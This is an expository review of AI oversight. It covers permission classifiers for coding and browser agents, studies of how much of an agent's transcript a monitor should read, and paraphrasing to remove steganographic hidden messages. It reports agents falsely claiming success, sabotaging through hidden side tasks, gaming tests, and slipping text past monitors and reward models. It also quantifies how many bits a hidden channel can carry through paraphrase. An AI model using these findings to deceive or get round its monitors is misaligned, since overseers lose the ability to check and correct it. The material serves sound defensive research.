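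*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its 128 requests made the user's aim clear but left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous requests, which differ from ordinary use.

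Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing the files that record a system's state. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance at separating the two.

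These results cover the whole system, so they don't show what hiding the agent's explanations contributed. But they suggest that when a user's request is ambiguous, the request and a list of commands often don't contain enough information to determine its scope.

### Values and tasks with no visible origin

In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the command names a job "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection from prompt injection.

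Sometimes the agent can put the missing information into the command. The classifier blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the text it receives. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can then retry with the exact path written out, so the classifier can see what would be deleted. This doesn't help with the job on the cluster, because the classifier can see the job's name but not who owns it.

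A different problem arises when an agent delegates part of its work to a *subagent*, which has its own transcript. In that transcript, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old branches, and the agent tells a subagent to delete every stale branch on the team's server. A classifier that read only the subagent's transcript would see what looked like a clear order from the user.

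Anthropic runs the classifier when the agent delegates a task to a subagent. The classifier still has the user's real messages then, so it can detect an instruction that was the agent's own choice and block it. It also reviews each of the subagent's actions under the usual rules. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history in case a prompt injection took control partway through. If it finds a problem, the software delivers the subagent's report with a warning. The actions have already run by then, so this check can only stop the damage from spreading.

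The classifier now also reads the subagent's final report and the messages agents send one another. It reviews these, even though they are the agents' own words, because another agent will act on them.

### Adding facts that the agent didn't write

By August 2026, Anthropic had improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public and what state it is in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the two-week test that prompted these changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After the changes, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

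These are also the developer's figures, and the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Apollo kept a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of this set too, the new one missed about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic did not publish a new false positive rate with these results, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions overall.

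The new facts come from the software around the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code runs git's status check and passes the result to the classifier. The check includes untracked files, even if the project's settings would normally hide them. Before the agent sends code to a server, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A server that the agent adds during the session doesn't count as trusted.

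This information resembles the tool results that Anthropic removes, but the software controls what gets checked and passes on only a narrow result. An attacker can plant a persuasive paragraph in a web page, but can do much less with a report that unsaved changes exist. This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely most on the features that are hardest to manipulate. Companies can also write extensions that give the classifier more context, but an extension that copied text from a web page would bring back the risk that Anthropic removed tool results to avoid.

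In August the company also compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

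In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any version could stop an ordinary-looking command that downloads a malicious package. The harmful part is in the package, which the classifier doesn't read.

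### Reviewers that read more, and less

OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. It might therefore be able to trace "abc123" to a search result, but it has to resist persuasion by the agent and instructions planted by strangers.

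*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. Testers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Its 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real incidents, so the figures don't show which choice of inputs is better.

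A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned doesn't settle this either. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic's reviewer had almost none to prevent, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer.

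Google's reviewer for Chrome reads even less than Anthropic's. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent that reads web pages and decides what to click or type next. Anyone who can post a product review could plant instructions for the agent in it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal, and can veto it.

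The critic sees only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content. If a user is shopping for a T-shirt, the metadata might show that the agent has proposed adding an item to the basket on a particular site. If the critic vetoes the action, the agent gets feedback and makes a new plan. If its plans keep failing, it can return control to the user.

Google also uses a gating function to decide which websites are relevant to the task, and it doesn't read web content either. Parker says the earlier dual-LLM pattern and Google DeepMind's CaMeL partly inspired the critic. Both designs keep untrusted text away from the model that has authority to act.

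Parker argues that the critic can manage with less context because it has the simpler job of approving or rejecting actions. That is plausible when the agent asks to visit an unrelated banking site. It is less convincing when the right decision depends on the page, for example if the small print turns a single purchase into a subscription. Parker gives no error rates, so we don't know how much hiding the page reduces the critic's accuracy.

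### Who could have written it

Claude Code and Chrome both select what a reviewer sees mainly by who could have written it, rather than by length. Claude Code's classifier can receive long messages from the user but no text from web pages, however short. OpenAI's reviewer applies a looser rule.

| Input | Who can write it | Claude Code | Codex | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | Shown | Shown | Shown |
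| The agent's visible messages | The agent | Hidden | Shown | Hidden |
| The agent's reasoning | The agent | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Tool results and web pages | Often anyone | Hidden | Shown | Hidden |
| The proposed action | The agent | Full command | Full request | Metadata only |

In the August results, the classifier received more information and missed fewer attacks, which a limit on the amount of text would not explain. Length may still matter, as Anthropic suspects, but the added facts were useful and hard for an attacker to control.

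Christiano's limit on message length applies no matter who wrote the message, and a developer could in principle test the overseer on every message short enough to be allowed. Selecting text by author lets the reviewer handle realistic tasks, but it gives up that exhaustive test and depends on correctly identifying who wrote each text.

The software can attribute text to the wrong author. In the subagent's transcript, an agent's instruction sits where the user's message should be. A user might also paste a stranger's email into a request, or download a project whose CLAUDE.md someone else wrote. The software would then pass a stranger's words to the classifier as the user's own.

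The reviewer also has to read the proposed action, which the agent writes. A command can contain a file name, a comment or a message to colleagues, and any of these could include an argument for approval. Chrome's use of metadata leaves less room for this, but the agent still proposes the action after reading the page, so Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic *directly*.

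## How much of an agent's transcript a monitor should read

Anthropic's action reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. Baker and colleagues' monitor, however, caught 95% of coding cheats when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it couldn't. Both results could hold because the two systems do different jobs. But among experiments that kept the job fixed and changed only what the monitor read, some found that reading more helped and others found that it hurt.

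### Evidence for showing everything

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues gave a strong monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, three views of other models' work: only the reasoning, only the actions (here including tool results and the final answer), and everything.

They score a monitor by multiplying the share of target cases it flags by the share of other cases it leaves alone:

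$$\text{g-mean}^2 = (1-\text{false negative rate})\,(1-\text{false positive rate})$$

A reviewer that misses 20% of harmful branch clean-ups and blocks 2% of harmless ones has a g-mean² of 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.784. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because it depends on how often a model misbehaves. If 1% of episodes are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its g-mean² is 0.

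A weakness of the metric is that it treats missed harmful episodes and false alarms alike. A monitor that misses 2% of harmful episodes and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones also scores 0.784, though in ordinary use it would overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

Monitors that read only actions scored poorly. Those that read only the reasoning did much better, even without the final answer, and those that read everything generally did best. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse with actions alone, in models that pass text through the same layers several times. In some examples, the reasoning mentioned a cue that had influenced the final answer, but the answer left it out.

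Some of OpenAI's tests are bound to favour monitors that can read the model's reasoning, because they test whether the monitor can detect how the model reasoned. In one group, experts listed every theorem that could lead to the right answer to a mathematics or physics problem, and the monitor had to find signs that the model had used one of them. A monitor that sees only a final number has little evidence of this.

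Another group adds something to the prompt, such as a hint, and asks whether it influenced the answer. Nobody can tell from a single answer, since the model might have chosen it without the hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it. If the hint never steers the model away from that option, it must have influenced at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least that share of them gets the maximum score for catching influenced answers.

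This method is sensitive to noise when a hint has little effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run to random variation. The researchers now use some of the samples to decide whether the hint had an effect and the rest to score the monitor.

In the tests closest to safety work, a monitor judges whether an agent cheated, lied or carried out sabotage. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning caught most of this misbehavior. The clearest exception was a set of tasks the agent couldn't complete because tools or information were missing. To lie about these tasks, the agent only had to claim success, which takes no planning, and some of the lies left no sign in the reasoning.

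The labels in these tests aren't perfect either. OpenAI made some programming tasks "impossible" by setting a length limit far shorter than a known solution, and counted any program that passed as cheating. But other researchers found that a model could sometimes pass honestly. In one case it replaced a 1,317-character solution with one of 93 characters, just under the limit of 96. A monitor that correctly didn't flag that solution would have been scored as missing a cheat.

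Guan and colleagues also report a few cases in which text in an agent's final response fooled the monitors OpenAI uses during training. The text seemed designed to fool a reward model. So reading more text can make even a strong monitor perform worse, although it helped on average. How much it helps also depends on the agent. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models.

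A prototype test called SHUSHCAST measures how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps monitors catch one kind of misbehaviour. Agents work on a software task while completing a side task that the monitor doesn't know about. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. Averaged over several monitors, they caught 52% of GPT-5's side tasks without its reasoning and 80% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. The researchers had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors were already catching most of its side tasks without them.

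These figures are preliminary. The test had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and about six innocent runs determined each threshold. The researchers first reported a gain of more than 50 points for GPT-5, then corrected it to 28 in July 2026.

Some runs were also too long for a monitor to read, and most of these included reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the most trouble, with 23% of the runs exceeding its context window. The catch rates above leave out runs that a monitor couldn't read, so they make giving reasoning to weak monitors look somewhat better than it is.

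### When a selection beat the whole record

Another experiment, from early 2026, gave monitors four views of an agent's record:

- **Actions:** the tool calls.
- **Reasoning:** everything else the agent wrote.
- **Both:** the full sequence of reasoning and tool calls.
- **Excerpts:** a few passages that another model had picked out as suspicious.

The last view comes from a method called *extract-and-evaluate*. One model, the Extractor, reads the reasoning and actions and assesses whether they look suspicious. It quotes the passages that suggest they are, but doesn't give a score. A second model, the Evaluator, receives only those quotations and a description of the agent's assigned task, and judges how suspicious the run is.

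The researchers tested eight combinations of monitor and environment. In seven of them, some restricted view beat the full record, which the researchers call the *less-is-more effect*. The best view in all seven was the excerpts. Showing only the actions was never the best view and was the worst in five of the eight combinations. Monitors therefore did much better with selected parts of the reasoning than with none of it.

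The largest gain came in BigCodeBench-Sabotage, where agents write short programs and may slip in a flaw. With GPT-4.1-mini as both Extractor and Evaluator, using excerpts beat the next-best method's detection rate by 16.8 percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate. Replacing only the Evaluator with the larger GPT-4.1 increased the lead to 31.5 points. This upgrade costs little because the Evaluator reads far less text than the Extractor.

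The exception was SHADE-Arena, where agents carry out long tasks as personal assistants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best there when it read all the reasoning and actions. The Extractor fairly often treated a side task as harmless or produced a justification for it. It therefore failed to quote the most suspicious passages, which the Evaluator could not recover.

The researchers read the transcripts to find out why the full record caused trouble. Agents often disclosed their side tasks and sometimes quoted the instructions for them. The monitors treated this as evidence that the user had asked for the side task, even though the user's real instructions were in the same record. In the branches example, an agent might write that it "also needs to clear the shared server, as requested", and a monitor could accept that phrase without checking it against the four-word request. An Evaluator that has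 only the request and the quoted line is more likely to notice that they don't match.

SHUSHCAST's monitors made similar mistakes. GPT-4o detected that one agent had run a program that looks for security weaknesses, but judged that this might be part of the assigned task. In such cases the monitor has found the evidence but misjudged it, so a longer transcript would help only if it ruled out the innocent explanation.

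In all three environments, excerpts helped GPT-4.1-mini more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A stronger monitor is probably more likely to compare the agent's account with the user's instructions without help, so it would gain less from excerpts but still miss whatever the Extractor overlooks.

Transcript length also seems to matter. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent with its reasoning mode on and off. Monitors that read only what the agent wrote outside its tool calls caught 61.7% of subtle side tasks with reasoning off, but 20.0% with it on, when the transcripts were about ten times longer. With the best view for each mode, however, the agent was easier to monitor with reasoning on. Its longer text contained more useful evidence, but the monitors needed help to find it.

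Extract-and-evaluate is a milder restriction than the one in Claude Code, because the system as a whole still reads the full transcript and only the model that gives the verdict sees just part of it. The Extractor is therefore still exposed to persuasive text, which is how the method failed in SHADE-Arena.

### Judges who read the reasoning behind an answer

Researchers have studied persuasion more directly by asking models to judge answers already known to be right or wrong. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. Other models, and another copy of Qwen3-8B, then judged each answer, once with the reasoning behind it and once without.

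| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without reasoning | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the reasoning made the weakest judge in the table accept almost every answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find mistakes, and their overall accuracy rose by 12.8 and 8.2 points. But both also rejected many more correct answers, probably because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If most of the answers had been correct, the same change in Claude's behaviour would have lowered its accuracy.

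A bad judge can also look good when most of the answers it judges are correct. On a set of easy mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were right, the weak judges' accuracy rose sharply when they saw the reasoning because they accepted nearly every answer.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge, even the strong ones, became more likely to accept them after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer.

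They also tested whether judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into it, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Without the statements, Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of the answers in this sample. It accepted 61% of the same answers when the statements came at the start of the reasoning and 86% when they came at the end. A limitation of the whole study is that the judges had to give a verdict without thinking first, whereas a deployed monitor could normally think first.

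Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a different effect when overseers could check the facts. The overseers reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Each wrong recommendation failed one criterion, and the overseer always had a customer review that showed the failure. The explanation of how the assistant had reached its recommendation varied from none to a step-by-step description of its checks. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have verified the criterion that the recommendation failed.

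The overseers rejected 60% of the correct recommendations when given a detailed account, up from 39% with no account. They caught nearly all the errors either way, 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one.

Chen and colleagues analysed this with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes-or-no judgements. *Sensitivity*, *d*′, measures how well a judge separates good work from bad. The *criterion*, *c*, measures how much evidence of a problem the judge needs before it rejects, and a lower value means that it rejects more readily. If *H* is the share of errors rejected, *F* is the share of correct work rejected, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, then

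$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

With detailed accounts, the overseers could tell good from bad about as well as before (*d*′ went from 2.42 to 2.66), but they were more suspicious (*c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59). On OpenAI's metric, their score would have dropped from about 0.60 to 0.40, although they missed no more errors. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the recommendations are wrong, the detailed account is worth showing only when a missed error is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

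The two strongest of the five overseers, both Claude Opus models, changed much less. The share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 22% to 30% for one and from 26% to 37% for the other. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the worst affected, it rose from 58% to 96%. That model was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Much of the suspicion came from how the evidence was presented. The reviews behind these figures didn't name the restaurant they described, so an overseer often couldn't tell whether a complaint about prices applied to the recommended one. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced Qwen3-Next-80B's wrongful rejections under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. The three susceptible models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer.

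Tu and colleagues' judges could check a fluent argument only against their own knowledge, and the weak ones believed it. Chen and colleagues' overseers had the contrary evidence in front of them, and an argument gave them more claims to doubt. Real monitoring often falls between these cases. SHADE-Arena's monitors could check the agent against the user's instructions, as Chen's overseers could check arguments against the reviews, but they sometimes believed the agent anyway. The contradiction was harder to spot because it was somewhere in a long record rather than in one of seven short reviews.

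### What the record allows and what the monitor achieves

A monitor can fail because the record doesn't contain the answer or because it makes poor use of the record. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures the two separately with the *total variation distance*, which describes how different two probability distributions are. Let *P*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) be the probability that a harmless run produces record *t*, and *P*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) the probability that a harmful run does. Then

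$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \big|P_0(t) - P_1(t)\big|$$

The distance is 0 if both kinds of run produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record can come from both. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful runs they flag and the share of harmless runs they pass. No monitor that reads a single record can score more than

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

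For example, suppose a monitor of branch clean-ups sees only which kind of deletion the agent used.

| What the record shows | Harmless runs | Harmful runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deletion | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Ordinary deletion | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| No deletion | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The distance is half of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4, so the cap is 70%. A monitor reaches that cap by flagging every forced deletion and nothing else, which catches 50% of harmful runs and passes 90% of harmless ones. To do better, even a more intelligent monitor would need to see something beyond this record, such as the user's request.

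More text can raise the best performance a monitor could achieve but never lower it, for the same reason that extra evidence never makes Blackwell's ideal judge do worse. So if a monitor does better with a shortened record, it wasn't making full use of the complete one. The less-is-more effect is therefore evidence of a limitation in the monitors, and it doesn't show that the removed text had no value.

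Models can fall far short of the best possible score. In Xu's main experiment, an assistant tells a customer one of their stored details, but sometimes gives another customer's instead. When both customers' details came at random from the same pool, the distance was 0, and all nine models scored about 50%, which was the best possible. When the leaked detail was plainly of the wrong kind, as in "your delivery address is O+", the distance was 1 and a 20-line program got every case right, but the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached only 70%.

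Xu then added one sentence to ask whether the detail was of the right kind for the request. The average score of the seven models tested with and without this sentence rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. When the distance was 0, the sentence made no difference, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, Xu gave monitors evidence that a single conversation can't contain. One version added a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and another added the customer's true detail. Xu tested each version with and without an explicit rule for making the comparison.

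| What the monitor had | Average score without the rule | Average score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run as well | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The true detail as well | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitors had to imagine the second run, and doing so didn't help. Real evidence without the rule didn't help much either. A developer who shows a monitor more without changing its instructions may therefore see little benefit and wrongly conclude that the extra evidence was useless.

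The rule also has to specify what to compare, because two runs of a language model rarely use the same words. A rule that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail, but just 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response, which nobody had anticipated. A rule that flagged any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean responses, more than the narrower rule did.

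Anwar and colleagues similarly divide a monitor's error into an information gap and an *elicitation error*, the monitor's failure to judge correctly from what it knows. They expect elicitation error to be the larger part with current models. A developer can reduce it with a more capable monitor, more computation or better ways of eliciting the monitor's judgement.

### Monitor strength, length and claims that a monitor can check

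Strong monitors can usually read the whole transcript. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested monitors that read part of an agent's reasoning and predict whether it will follow a prompt injection. Two weaker monitors performed clearly below an estimated ceiling in all 15 comparisons, while three stronger ones did so in only 3 of 18. In 15 runs, two of the stronger monitors gave low risk estimates after reading the first 30% of the reasoning, even though the agent was already set to comply. In nine of those runs, that part never mentioned the injection, so what the monitors missed wasn't in the text they read.

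However, general benchmark scores may be a poor guide. Xu found no sign that more capable models had smaller gaps, although with nine models the test could detect only a large effect. Guan and colleagues found that extra thinking improved a weak monitor's results, and improved them faster when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Giving a weak monitor more time to think may therefore be an alternative to giving it less text.

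The cleanest evidence on length comes from *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026), which varied how many planned actions a monitor reviews at once. Monitors reviewed pairs of plans that were identical except for one error, with each pair shown at five lengths. When monitors reviewed more actions at once, they caught more errors but also rejected more of the clean plans. The difference between the two rates was greatest at one or two actions for all six monitors in both domains.

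That difference can never exceed Xu's total variation distance, which doesn't fall as the stretch gets longer. The monitors were therefore making worse use of the text, and a developer could help them by having them review a long plan in short sections. But Han and colleagues planted single errors, and harm that emerges only from several actions together would be harder to see when reviewing one action at a time.

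Longer transcripts make some monitors less accurate, but not all. Xu lengthened the transcript from 2 turns to 64 for monitors that had both a second run and the rule. Two of the seven models got worse, by up to 39 points, while the others stayed level or improved. Developers would have to test their own monitor, since an average over models would describe none of them well.

It also matters whether the monitor can check what the agent tells it. An agent's statement that the user approved a deletion is dangerous if the monitor sees it alone, but much less so if the monitor also sees the user's messages and is instructed to compare them. If a developer has to cut something, it is better to cut the agent's account of its work than the evidence that could confirm or refute it. Anthropic's additions to Claude Code's reviewer, such as a report on unsaved changes, follow this pattern.

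A monitor that can't see an agent's reasoning may miss things that the agent's actions don't show. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that normally read only actions, because an agent's reasoning may be unavailable or misleading. In a comparison, access to the reasoning helped when it revealed a side task that left no evidence in the agent's tool calls, so no selection of actions would have exposed it.

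A developer whose monitor does better on shortened records can find out why by giving a stronger monitor both the shortened and full records. If the stronger monitor does better with the full records, the omitted text was useful but the first monitor couldn't handle it, so the restriction should last only until the developer can afford a better monitor. If the stronger monitor also does worse with the full records, the omitted text is probably misleading enough to justify a lasting restriction.

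## Paraphrasing text to remove hidden messages

A developer can also have a paraphraser rewrite a text before passing it to a reader, so that the reader gets everything except the original wording. This makes sense if the wording might carry a second message that the developer can't see.

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a version of this problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, but only if he can read them, so the prisoners have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. The warden may also alter a letter before he delivers it. If he rewrites every letter in his own words, he can destroy hidden messages that he would have missed by only reading.

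In AI systems, the two prisoners may be two models that exchange messages, or one model that writes down its reasoning and reads it back later. The paraphraser rewrites the text before the reader sees it, keeping the meaning but replacing choices of wording that could carry a hidden message. This is a garbling in Blackwell's sense, so an ideal reader can't learn more from the rewritten text than from the original. The loss is worthwhile if it is mostly information the developer didn't want the reader to have.

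### How much gets through a rewrite

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, first showed that hidden reasoning could be useful to a model. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to work out a user's politics from indirect clues and give political opinions that matched. A model that answered immediately matched the user 54% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained to hide one intermediate result in innocent-looking text. In two of the six training runs, the model did not learn to do this.

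They then tested paraphrasing as a defence, in four steps:

1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the hiding method tries to recover the string from the rewritten answer.
4. GPT-4 compares the answer with a reference answer, before and after rewriting, to check that its quality has survived.

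If the string has *n* bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction *f* of answers, the hidden capacity per answer is

$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

Here *H*(*f*) = −*f* log<sub>2</sub> *f* − (1 − *f*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *f*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given string arrived intact.

For example, a 30-bit string that arrives intact 5% of the time gives a capacity of about 1.2 bits, a little less than 5% of 30. The formula underestimates the capacity because it treats a partly recovered string as a complete loss, but two other estimation methods gave similar results.

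Before paraphrasing, some methods of hiding messages carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all methods carried fewer than 2 bits per answer, and only those that damaged the answers most carried more than 1. Roger and Greenblatt express this as a limit of about 3 bits per kilobyte (1,000 characters of English text). The limit depends on both paraphrasing and a check that penalises odd-looking answers.

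This limit comes from experiments, and it holds only if models can't hide information better than the researchers' methods did. Those methods had advantages that a model might lack, such as help from other programs and a way of hiding the message that was agreed in advance. But a very capable model might find irregularities in language that no researcher would think of using.

### What a long chain of thought could still carry

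Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. At about four characters per token, that is 80 kilobytes, so at 3 bits per kilobyte the rewritten text could carry

$$80 \times 3 = 240 \text{ bits}$$

This is enough to answer 240 yes-or-no questions, or to spell out 30 characters at 8 bits each.

For comparison, Roger and Greenblatt found that the average answer from a small Llama 2 model contained 783 bits of entropy in 1,274 characters, or about 615 bits per kilobyte. Entropy here measures how much freedom the model had in choosing its words, which roughly limits how much information those choices could carry without changing how the model normally writes. At that rate, the whole chain of thought would contain about 49,000 bits, so paraphrasing would remove more than 99% of the theoretical capacity for a hidden message.

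Whether the remaining 240 bits matter depends on what the model would use them for. They leave little room for a long hidden calculation, but the model needs only one bit to signal another model to approve a request.

The calculation also assumes that the model never works from its original text. If the paraphraser starts only after the model has finished, the model has already used any information it hid, and rewriting only keeps that information from later readers. To prevent hidden reasoning, the paraphraser has to rewrite each passage before the model writes the next. With 4-kilobyte passages, the model could carry forward about 12 hidden bits from each earlier passage, but paraphrasing would not limit how much it could hide in the passage it is still writing. Shorter passages reduce that amount but interrupt the model more often.

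### A paraphraser that can't read the message

A paraphraser has to understand a text well enough to preserve its meaning, but if it also understands a hidden message, it may preserve that too. Roger and Greenblatt therefore assume that the paraphraser is too weak to understand the hidden message and preserve it. In most of their experiments, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase text from GPT-4, a stronger model.

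This worked because rewriting a good answer is often easier than producing one. On mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers. They also did better than reasoning that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the paraphraser was passing on useful content and not just solving the problem again. The comparison was based on GPT-4's ratings of the reasoning, not on whether the final answer was correct.

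The assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the best models improve. If developers can trust only much weaker models not to read hidden messages, those models may not understand the text well enough to rewrite it.

A developer might do better with a paraphraser from an unrelated model family than with an older, weaker model from the same family as the one that wrote the text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write reasoning in a code and asked other models to extract a secret from it. Ordinary GPT-4.1 models did better than the more advanced GPT-5 models. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share habits that help them read each other's code, although GPT-5's stricter safety training could also explain the result.

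### Hidden messages are easier than hidden reasoning

A model can pass on a hidden message by concealing a value it already has. To reason in secret, it has to conceal each intermediate result, read it back and use it to compute the next one. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel tested these abilities separately in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (September 2026). They also tested illegible reasoning, in which the model computes in a strange format without trying to make it look innocent.

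The researchers first tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, with instructions and examples but no training. Several models could hide a given message accurately without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When the models had to compute the hidden values themselves, they got the first few right and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models worked out those first values internally and merely wrote them down. On a harder task designed to require written steps, no model scored higher with hidden reasoning than with no reasoning.

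Reinforcement learning produced the same gap. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned hidden messaging almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training in hidden reasoning, it encoded 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also trained models on finished examples, so that the models didn't have to discover the behaviour themselves. The table shows how many steps these models needed to reach 95% accuracy on one task.

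| Model | Hidden messaging | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not reached in 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not reached in 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not reached in 2,000 |

Every model learned illegible reasoning in at most 200 steps. The models could therefore learn to hide values and to compute in a strange format, but had trouble doing both while writing a sensible answer to another question. Schulz and colleagues suspect that this is too much for the network to do at once, but they didn't test this.

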